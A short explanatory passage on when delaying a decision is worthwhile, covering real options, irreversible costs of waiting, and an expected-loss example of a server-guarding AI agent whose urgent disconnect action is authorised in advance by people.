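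OECD notes that delay gains nothing if nothing new will be learned. Asking the same model the same question tomorrow doesn't count as learning something new, because the builder can draw those samples today. The agent must also still be able to change its decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) cites a warning that a decision made in stages is a real option only if there is a credible right to choose later, a limited loss and a meaningful decision left to make. A payment scheduled for tomorrow is not a real option if the bank won't cancel it.

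Delay can itself do irreversible damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows more warming. In a simple climate model in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), acting now is better once the irreversible penalty for delay is large enough.

An agent that guards a company's servers can face the same problem. Suppose it sees signs of an attack that destroys files, and there is a 30% chance that the attack is real. Disconnecting the server would cost $2,000 in unsaved work. Waiting ten minutes for an analyst would cost $50,000 in lost data if the attack is real, an expected loss of $15,000. The agent should disconnect the server immediately, so someone has to authorise that action in advance.
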